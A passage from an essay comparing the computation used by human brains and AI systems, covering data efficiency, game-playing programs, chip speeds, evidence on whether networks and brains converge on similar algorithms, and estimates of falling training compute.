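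His figure for the person is high because it assumes five words every second for 64 years, with no breaks for sleep or silence. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 330 million. GPT-3 was trained on about 900 times that many. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 30,000 times what the person takes in.

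People learn from more than words, however. Cannell estimates that GPT-3's training text contains about 10¹² bits, a thousandth of what a person takes in through the senses over a lifetime. Seeing a dog probably makes the word "dog" easier to learn, but people blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the main reason people need so few words.

The gap is smaller for pictures. Cannell compares people with networks on the ImageNet photographs. By 2021, a network that had first learned from unlabelled pictures could match an expert's accuracy with about 100 labelled examples per category. A person would need about 40 hours to look at all those examples once, at a second or two each. Like the network, the person would already have seen many other images, perhaps a billion over years of seeing at one a second.

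Cannell estimates that a professional Go player plays about 4,000 games a year, or 40,000 in ten years, and that the program AlphaGo needed about 400,000 games to reach the level of a champion. He then argues that AlphaZero needed only 40,000, the same as a person, because it learned from 100,000 batches of about 4,000 positions each. But that makes 400 million positions, not the four million he wrote. At 100 positions a game, this is equivalent to four million games, or 100 times what a professional plays in ten years, although some of the positions may have been repeats.

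AlphaZero's experience includes both the moves it plays and the many imagined positions it evaluates before each move. Cannell thinks people imagine at least ten times fewer positions and learn more from each. He makes the same point about EfficientZero, which reached human level at Atari video games after the equivalent of two hours of play but also worked through a huge number of imagined states.

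### Worse algorithms, or more breadth

A language model takes 500 lifetimes of computation to train. One explanation is that the brain has better algorithms, at least for some tasks. According to Epoch AI's essay, a system's performance depends on its computation, data and algorithms. When the essay appeared, AI systems had at least as much computation as a brain and much more data but were not superhuman overall, so the brain's advantage must come from its algorithms.

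The other explanation is that the extra computation goes into breadth. A leading model can answer questions on law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, which no person can do. If it has learned what hundreds of specialists know, 500 lifetimes of computation is not obviously wasteful. It is hard to say how much computation that breadth should take, because the specialists also learned to walk, cook and recognise their friends, and much of what they know overlaps.

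Narrow tasks help to separate the explanations, because breadth can't account for differences between machines and people on them. Ruoss and colleagues report that AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. It ran its network 800 times per move in training, so if each game had 100 positions, the total is about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 10²² FLOP counting multiplications and additions separately. A grandmaster who has studied for 20,000 hours has used about 7 × 10²² FLOP, counting the whole brain. AlphaZero therefore did less computation to become a stronger player, but it needed perhaps a thousand times as many games.

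The result for Hex is more extreme. No training run in Jones's study used more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and his best networks played as well as MoHex on the largest board. A brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP in less than two minutes, which is too little time for anyone to master Hex. Again, the machine needed an enormous number of games, which it could easily generate.

In these games, machines learn less from each piece of experience than people do, but they also do much less computation on it, so needing more data doesn't necessarily mean needing more computation. This weakens the argument that a large training run implies poor algorithms. The argument still has some force for language, because new conversations are harder to generate than new games of Hex, and a program can check who won a game more easily than whether an answer to an ordinary question is right. A fairer test would train a model on one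 person's experience and measure how much computation it takes to reach that person's abilities, but nobody has recorded such a dataset.

Any working method gives an upper bound on the work a task needs. The games provide several upper bounds below what the brain uses, though only for narrow tasks. A machine that needs more work than a brain shows only that its designers haven't found a better method.

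### Why some tasks cost machines more

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they couldn't outline every cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. People find the outlining easy and the multiplication hard. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who thought that older skills are harder to reproduce because evolution has had longer to improve them.

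Epoch AI's essay adds a second condition: doing the task better must have helped an animal survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have improved it much. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it if others in its species are not, so evolution put little pressure on it. Computers exchange information far faster than people.

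On this account, the ratio of a brain's work to a machine's should vary by task. For seeing and moving, the brain's algorithms may be close to the best that neurons can run. For chess and arithmetic, the brain uses circuits that evolved for other purposes, so a program can do the same job with much less work. A measurement of the whole brain averages over tasks the brain does efficiently and tasks it does inefficiently.

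The essay suggests judging how much evolution has refined a skill by comparing the best people with typical people who have had equal practice. Mathematicians differ greatly in output, perhaps tenfold for genetic reasons alone, while nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. The essay predicted that machines would take over much of mathematics, programming, writing and management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Language models have since advanced much further in mathematics and programming than robots have in repairing cars.

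Robots might instead lag only because they lack training data. People have published huge amounts of text and code but few detailed recordings of how a plumber's hands move. The essay treats the supply of data as a separate cause. Recognising faces is also an old skill that matters to survival, yet machines trained on enough photographs do it very well. The essay describes its account as speculative.

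A machine's strengths also depend on the method it uses. Chess engines have beaten the best people for decades, but in April 2026 *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. Both kinds of machine play the same game, so evolution can't explain the difference between them.

The lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP also omits evolution's contribution. Epoch AI's essay argues that the genome cannot contain a trained brain. A hundred trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, while three billion pairs of DNA letters hold less than one gigabyte, much of which has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution could therefore pass on the brain's layout, its learning rules and some instincts, but the strengths of nearly all synapses must come from growth and experience.

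This makes a lifetime of learning a reasonable counterpart to a training run, but evolution's contribution may still be large. A good learning rule might fit into a few pages and still save a vast amount of computation, and nobody has counted how much computation evolution used to find it. The figure for Grok 4 likewise leaves out decades of research on how to design and train networks. Like anyone who goes to school, the model also learned from text in which people had recorded the results of their thinking.

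### How fast machines think

People often argue that machines will think thousands of times faster than humans. Neurons rarely fire more than a hundred times a second, while a processor's clock ticks a billion times a second. Even if a machine needed 1,000 ticks to do what a neuron does between spikes, it could do this a million times a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

Erdil objects that a chip does very little in one clock tick. He gives figures for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that runs at 1.41 billion ticks a second. Reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 ticks. One large enough to use most of the chip takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks.

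A typical language model has around 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two such multiplications in sequence. One token therefore takes

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

so the model produces 50 tokens a second.

Each layer takes 200 microseconds, which is 50 times as fast as one of the brain's ten-millisecond steps. But the model produces words only about 13 times as fast as a person speaks, since 50 tokens a second is about 38 words and a person says about three. The second ratio is smaller because the model passes through about 130 layers for each word, while the speaker's brain has time for only about 33 steps.

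Spending more money can raise these speeds. With the smallest multiplications, 100 layers would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model could produce about 1,100 tokens a second, but most of the chip would be idle. In 2024, Cerebras, which builds very large chips with memory beside the arithmetic units, reported that a model with 70 billion weights produced more than 2,000 tokens a second, about 500 times as fast as speech.

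A commenter on Erdil's post proposed going further by giving every weight its own multiplying circuit. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, but the commenter believed such hardware could think a million times as fast as a person. Erdil replied that 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The commenter answered that engineers would use many separate chips, each with its own clock and part of the network. Erdil considered the proposal quite speculative.

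Machines outpace people by much more in reading than in writing. According to Epoch AI's essay, many language models can read 50,000 words in about ten seconds and then answer difficult questions about them. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs more than three hours, about 1,200 times as long. A model reads this quickly because it has the whole text from the start and can process the words in parallel. It writes more slowly because each token depends on the ones before it.

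A machine can also be slower than a person who performs at the same level. According to Erdil, an ordinary computer in 1997 needed orders of magnitude more time than the top chess players to play as well as they did. The program had to examine so many positions that the computer's fast clock didn't make up the difference. Language models that write out their reasoning can be slower too. At 50 tokens a second, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes more than three minutes, which is much longer than a person needs for a problem they can solve at a glance, though still fast for one that would take them all afternoon.

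## Whether networks and brains arrive at the same algorithms

A machine can match a brain's results without matching its methods, just as two chess programs can play equally well while one does hundreds of times as much work. Cannell thinks the methods do match for tasks such as vision. His argument from convergence is that evolution and engineering search in very different ways, so if both arrived at similar algorithms, those algorithms are probably close to optimal.

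*Brain Efficiency* forecasts that if brains are near the physical limits, machines with general intelligence will have to resemble them, use computation and data in brain-like ways, and go through something like an upbringing. Cannell adds that this explains why deep learning, which he regards as reverse engineering of the brain, succeeded and why approaches unlike the brain failed. But this explanation weakens the argument from convergence, because similarities copied from the brain are much weaker evidence that an algorithm is the right one than similarities that arose independently.

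Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that a much better algorithm exists, and that evolution and engineers each had a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it does. If their searches were independent and both missed it, the chance that it exists falls to 20 per cent. If neurons are too slow to run it, evolution was certain to miss it, so only the engineers' failure is evidence against it and the chance is 33 per cent. If the engineers also stayed so close to the brain's design that they had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance is 47 per cent, slightly below the original 50 per cent.

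Engineers borrowed some features of neural networks from the brain. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based a layered pattern-recognition network on what neuroscientists had found in the visual cortex of cats, and later image classifiers kept much of its layout. Neuroscience had much less influence on backpropagation and the transformer.

Even without copying, the two searches may have shared a limit. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) note in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the transformer suits the parallel processing of graphics chips. A network that needs thousands of sequential steps trains slowly on such chips, so engineers have a reason to avoid it. Sara Hooker called this kind of selection "the hardware lottery" in 2020. If both searches favour wide, shallow computation, they could both find the best wide, shallow algorithm and miss a deeper one that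 needs less work. Their agreement would then be evidence about W_L, the least work within the brain's limits, but not about W₀, the least work without them.

Byrnes disputes that networks and brains arrive at the same algorithms. He thinks the cortex learns in a fundamentally different way from deep learning, but he has declined to explain how because he considers the information dangerous to publish.

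### What can be similar

A system's representation is the form in which it holds information, and its algorithm is the series of steps it takes. Two systems can share a representation but use different algorithms. Long multiplication and Karatsuba's method both use decimal digits, but they take different steps and do different amounts of work. Two systems can also run the same algorithm with different amounts of work. A chip that skips the silent units in a network performs fewer multiplications than one that processes every unit, though both compute the same thing.

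Scientists mostly compare representations, because recording activity is easier than working out the steps that produced it. These comparisons give only indirect evidence about the fixed-workload assumption, which is about algorithmic work.

### Edge detectors

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Artificial networks that classify photographs learn similar edge detectors in their first layer, although nobody programs them to. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a much simpler program to describe small patches of natural scenes with as few active elements as possible, and its elements also came to resemble edges.

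This is good evidence of convergence, since Olshausen and Field's program had no layers and was not trained to recognise objects. The likely cause is the pictures: objects have outlines, so a list of edges is a compact description of a scene for almost any learner.

However, edge detection is only the first step in recognition. In ResNet-152, the image classifier from Carlsmith's report, the first layer performs about one per cent of the multiplications. Even if that layer matched the brain perfectly, the layers that perform the rest might not.

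### Predicting neurons in the visual cortex

In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared later stages of visual processing in monkeys and artificial networks. They recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys looking at thousands of pictures of objects, and ran the same pictures through the networks. For each neuron, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's units to the neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then tested whether the same sum predicted its responses to the others.

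Networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the neurons' activity. The best one explained about half of the neurons' reliable variation, though it was trained without brain recordings. Linsley and colleagues recount that it even did better than a network trained directly to predict the neurons' activity. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped both the networks and the brain.

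The test measures whether a weighted sum can extract from the network the information that drives a neuron. Two systems can pass it while computing that information by different steps. Most of the networks, for example, lack the loops found in the visual cortex. The score also doesn't depend on the number of operations.

### More accurate networks that predict neurons less well

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested whether better performance always brings networks closer to the brain. If it does, the best modern classifiers should also best predict how neurons respond. The researchers compared 135 networks with recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw each picture many times in different positions, so the researchers could map which parts of the picture excited each neuron.

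The networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict the responses of the monkeys' neurons less well. These neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces. In the most accurate networks, even the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background.

A wider comparison by Linsley and colleagues found that networks predicted neurons' responses better as their ImageNet accuracy increased to about 70 per cent, and worse beyond that. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than the people tested, predicted these responses only as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019. The researchers also used a game in which people marked the parts of a picture that help to identify the object. The most accurate networks relied on other parts, including background textures and watermarks.

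A watermark can be a good clue to what a photograph on the internet shows, but there were no watermarks when brains evolved. The difference may therefore come from the task and the data. A second experiment in the 2023 study supports this. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of a picture other than those people had marked. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons better than any of the other networks did.

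One of the six was a version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The penalty made its representation more like the brain's. It changed the values of the network's weights but not their number, so the network performs as many multiplications on a picture as an ordinary ResNet-50.

The 2023 result is based on only 14 pictures for each monkey and on neurons from areas that respond especially to faces. Other researchers have found a less drastic pattern. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. As the networks grew, their choices kept becoming more like people's, but their match to neurons levelled off. In 2025 Joséphine Raugel and colleagues trained versions of the vision model DINOv3 and compared them with scans of human brains. The match improved with larger networks, longer training and pictures closer to what people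 normally see. Scans combine the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so a network could match them while differing from the brain in finer detail.

### High scores for uninteresting reasons

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected in 2022 that a network may predict a neuron's responses because the two respond to different things that occur together. Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of an elephant and a unit in the network responds to wrinkled grey skin. Photographs of elephants contain both, so the unit will predict the neuron well. A test that uses only ordinary photographs would miss the difference, which a picture of an elephant-shaped balloon would reveal.

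Language studies have a similar problem. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined data that researchers had used to compare language models with the brains of people reading. Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had split neighbouring scans between the fitting data and the test data. With that split, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. The team also found that each sentence's length and position in the passage were enough to explain the surprisingly high scores of untrained language models with random weights.

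In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data become more alike as they improve because they all model the same world. In one test they used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those ten pictures.

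The best pairs of models scored about 0.16, meaning they shared between one and two of the ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. The score compares only which things each model treats as alike, and models that compute very differently could still agree on that.

### A workspace in a language model

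According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly without our awareness. We become aware of information when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processors can read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar workspace in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

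For every token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which change in a layer's activity would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that token later. They called the set of these patterns the J-space. A pattern can be active even when the model never produces its token. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the pattern for "nine" appeared in its middle layers, followed by the pattern for "seven" in later ones.

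Gurnee and colleagues then changed the patterns to see what depended on them. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. When they removed the strongest patterns, Claude's accuracy on questions that take two steps of reasoning fell to almost zero, but it could still classify sentences and find answers in a text. Its performance on mathematics problems declined less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

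The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that learning systems converge on this kind of organisation under the right pressures. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped to develop the workspace theory of the brain, also suggest in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that it may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing. They find it striking that the workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it.

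This may be the best evidence for convergence beyond vision, but the two searches were not independent here either, because Claude learned from text that people wrote, much of which sets out human reasoning step by step. A model trained without human language would be a better test.

Researchers also disagree about how close the resemblance is. In one of the responses Anthropic published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. But they want more evidence that these form a single stream, as they would in a workspace. Some could instead be useful for arithmetic and others for writing stories, with little connection between them.

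Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, replicated the main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He had expected something similar because a network has to store intermediate results, such as the 7 in (3 + 4) × 2, and a common format helps if many parts of the network need them. Nanda adds that the method finds the variables a model is using but reveals little about how the model computes them. The method therefore provides evidence about representations but leaves most of the algorithm unknown.

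If the brain and Claude both have a workspace, they run it in different ways, perhaps partly because of the brain's limits. Dehaene and Naccache think that physical constraints favoured special neurons with long fibres to carry information across the brain. Claude uses the same units for this as for everything else. The brain keeps a thought active by sending signals around loops, whereas a transformer can look up what it computed at earlier words. People can hold only about three or four items in mind, but Claude's workspace may hold around six ideas in a single pass, and it can retrieve earlier ones without loss. Nobody has compared how many operations the two workspaces use.

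### Addition by rotation

For some small tasks, researchers have worked out a network's algorithm in full. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock, except that the count returns to 0 after 112. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total came to 113 or more, but the network uses rotations.

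An ordinary clock with 12 hours shows how. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 210° | −0.87 | −0.5 |

It then combines them with two rules from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

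For 9 and 7, the cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. These values correspond to 120 degrees, which is four o'clock, the correct answer for seven hours after nine o'clock.

The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but with 113 numbers on the circle, the candidates next to it score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network gets around this by using five circles at once. Each step covers 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores a total of 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

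The network learned this way of adding without help, and no school teaches it, but it takes much more work than the usual method. For every sum, the network uses nearly all of its roughly 200,000 weights, not counting the table that encodes its inputs, while the usual method needs one addition, one comparison and at most one subtraction. Nothing in training rewarded using fewer operations, because their number was fixed from the start. An unfamiliar algorithm can therefore be much less efficient than a familiar one.

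Networks don't always arrive at the same algorithm as one another, either. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could lead it to a different method for the same sums. These networks represented the numbers in much the same way, on circles, but worked from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of multiplying sines and cosines as above. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues replied that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Which view is right depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm, a difficulty Carlsmith also met when he tried to define "brain-like".

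### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models also learn their own ways to add. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36 + 59 =". They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable copy, followed how its features influenced one another, and checked the result by suppressing features in the original model.

Claude added the two numbers using two parallel paths. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, in the range from 88 to 97. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

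When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of addition, separately from learning to add.

Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the mistakes people make about their own thinking. In a Swedish experiment from 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. People's and models' descriptions of their methods are therefore poor evidence that the methods are alike.

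How much Claude differs from a person here is also unclear, because the school method is a procedure for use on paper and mental arithmetic may work differently. In 1999 Dehaene and colleagues found that exact addition relies more on brain areas involved in language, while estimating a sum relies more on areas involved in quantity and space. People may therefore have counterparts to both of Claude's paths, though the experiment used separate tasks and did not show that the brain combines the two processes in a single sum.

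The study doesn't suggest that Claude's method saves work, since a pocket calculator adds the same numbers with a tiny fraction of the operations.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero offers a cleaner test of convergence than Claude does, because it learned chess only from games against itself. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues searched its network for ideas from human chess, such as the value of the pieces and threats to the king. They found that the network had come to represent many of these ideas during training. AlphaZero had evidently learned some of the same things about the game as people had, without copying their moves.

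In a study first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lack. They compared the lines of play its search selected with weaker ones, and found patterns of activity in the network that distinguished the two. They kept the patterns that they could teach to another copy of the network through examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

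They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these patterns. Each player tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles that used the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles. Some solutions went against the usual principles of chess, for instance by giving up material or moving a piece to an odd-looking square for a long-term advantage. Four players are too few to measure the effect well, and they may have improved partly through practice with this kind of puzzle.

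If the players did learn something new, people had missed ideas that a human brain can learn, despite centuries of play. That counts against treating the methods people already have as the best available. It does not support the objection's second premise, which concerns algorithms that the brain's limits exclude. A study like this could hardly find one, since it can succeed only with ideas that a grandmaster can learn. A player can also recognise a good sacrifice without running AlphaZero's network or search, so the experiment doesn't show how much work the same idea takes in a brain and in AlphaZero.

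## Records of falling work, and forecasts that used the brain as a yardstick

If chess players could overlook good ideas for centuries, programmers may also have overlooked algorithms that need less work. The history of computing shows how often people have later found such algorithms. It also includes forecasts that assumed a machine would need as much computation as the brain, and some are now old enough to compare with what happened.

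### Algorithms in textbooks

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each containing the methods for one problem. The family for sorting by comparison, for instance, has 18 members. They considered only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and counted a new method as an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case work grows with the size of the input.

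Just under half of the families improved little or not at all after the first algorithm. Another 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, typically because the first method took exponential time and a later one did not. One example is arranging a search tree so that the most frequent look-ups take the fewest steps. Trying every arrangement takes exponential time, but in 1971 Hu and Tucker published a method that takes on the order of n log n steps.

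| Size of the input | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 18% | 6% |
| A million | 30% | 15% |
| A billion | 43% | 28% |

The figures rise with the size of the input because a lower growth rate saves more on a larger problem. They leave out constant factors, which can make a method useless in practice, as with the galactic algorithm for multiplication. Sherry and Thompson therefore reconstructed the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of the families, and found almost no general tendency for the constants to get worse.

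The problem families that showed no improvement may include problems whose first algorithm was already optimal, problems that remain intractable and problems that few people worked on. The survey does not separate these, so it gives no estimate of how often a familiar method is the best one. It is also a poor guide to how likely the brain's method is to be the best. Many first algorithms were brute-force methods, whereas evolution has refined nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, and a refined method probably leaves less to improve. The survey gives little support to either side, because a method in long use may be near the minimum amount of work or very far from it.

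### The falling cost of training a network

For neural networks, researchers usually fix a level of performance and compare the training compute, the total computation used to produce a model, needed to reach it in different years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early comparison in 2020. They trained later networks only until they were as accurate as AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the growth of deep learning. A network from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which is a reduction of about 1.7-fold a year over seven years. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes OpenAI's estimate that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would have cut costs by a factor of 11 over the same period.

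Retraining hundreds of large language models to compare them this way would cost too much, so later estimates are statistical. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, used the published results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a margin of error from 1.8 to 6.4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the 8.4-month figure alongside several others.

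Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability by test results instead. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the training method. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying the computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

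This result depends heavily on k. Meta's Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold fall each year and its Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold fall, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

In 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated that the computation needed to reach a level of ability that an earlier model had reached falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This fall is called catch-up progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold.

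| Estimate | Fixed result | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy in predicting text | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Position on a scale of 38 tests | 6-fold |
| Scher, 2025 | Ability that an earlier model had reached | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they leave out different things. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can train a small network on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. The count for the small network then omits the computation used to train the original model, so Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their data. Newer models also do more work on each answer by reasoning at length. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite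 an estimate that learning to do this is worth as much as ten times the training compute. Some of the measured fall in training work therefore reflects work moved from training to use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

The work of running a finished model is a closer counterpart to W, the work the brain does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a set of hard science questions fell 3.2-fold a year (margin of error 1.5 to 6.8). Raw prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the roughly threefold fall to distillation, and argues that estimates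 for training and for running look alike but measure quite different things.

All these estimates are evidence against the idea that an ability requires a fixed number of operations, since developers have repeatedly reached the same scores with a fraction of the earlier computation. But a fall from a high starting point doesn't show that the computation can drop below the brain's. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a brain does in 32 years. If the computation needed for the same ability fell threefold a year, it would match the brain's total after almost six years. Only a further fall would show that less computation than the brain's is enough, and it would show this only for the abilities that the tests measure.

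### Where the gains come from

Better training text may explain much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated two changes that happened together between 2019 and 2025. One was the move from the design and training method of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to those of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The other was the move from GPT-2's kind of training text, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to much larger collections that programs had filtered for quality. The change in text accounted for most of the gain. Choosing better text reduces the work of training, so the finding is still evidence that the workload is not fixed. But it is weak evidence for a new kind of algorithm, because the network learns from the better text in the same way as before.

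Gundlach and colleagues looked for the gains in the networks themselves by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the older recurrent design it replaced. Together, all the improvements reduced computation by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. The total was still below 100 after including other researchers' figures for improvements that Gundlach's team couldn't test, such as better text. By comparison, Ho's 2024 study implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

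Most of the missing gains appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew as they demanded more accuracy, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. If the trend continues, the advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of computation that developers used in 2017. At 2023 amounts, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers saves a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text saves another 3.7, and the remaining changes 2.6:

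352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest network had only 29 million weights. Someone might also find settings that make LSTMs work better.

If the savings depend on scale, a yearly rate of progress can be misleading. Suppose a company trains the same transformer design every year, each time with more computation. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, even though nobody has invented anything new, while its efficiency stays at about twice that of a slightly simpler transformer.

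Replacing LSTMs with transformers was a change of algorithm, so it bears more directly on the objection to the fixed-workload assumption than any yearly rate does. An LSTM, like other recurrent networks, must process the words of a text one at a time, while a transformer in training processes them all at once. The biggest saving Gundlach and colleagues found therefore came with a large cut in serial depth, which favours Cannell's view that wide, shallow computation loses little.

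However, a transformer can also access any earlier word directly, which the brain's sparse wiring rules out. The transformer, which lacks this limit, needed less work than the LSTM, which has it, as the objection's third premise would predict. But the brain is not an LSTM, and its method may be better than either design.

In 2024 Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, started a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest is named after NanoGPT, the simple training program its code descends from. The starting version took 45 minutes. By the middle of 2025 the record was under three minutes, though the contestants' programs were still transformers. Part of the speedup came from less precise arithmetic and from keeping the chips busier, neither of which reduces the number of operations. Some came from Muon, a new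 rule for adjusting weights, which does reduce that number. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, later reported that Muon roughly halved the computation needed to train much larger models.

### Algorithms found by machines

People made most of these improvements, and they may all have overlooked the same possibilities, some of which programs that search for algorithms could try.

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, searched for ways to multiply matrices by playing a game in which each move adds one multiplication. Strassen's method needs 49 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic where the numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. For five-by-five matrices in the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a method with 96 multiplications, and within days the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer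 found one with 95.

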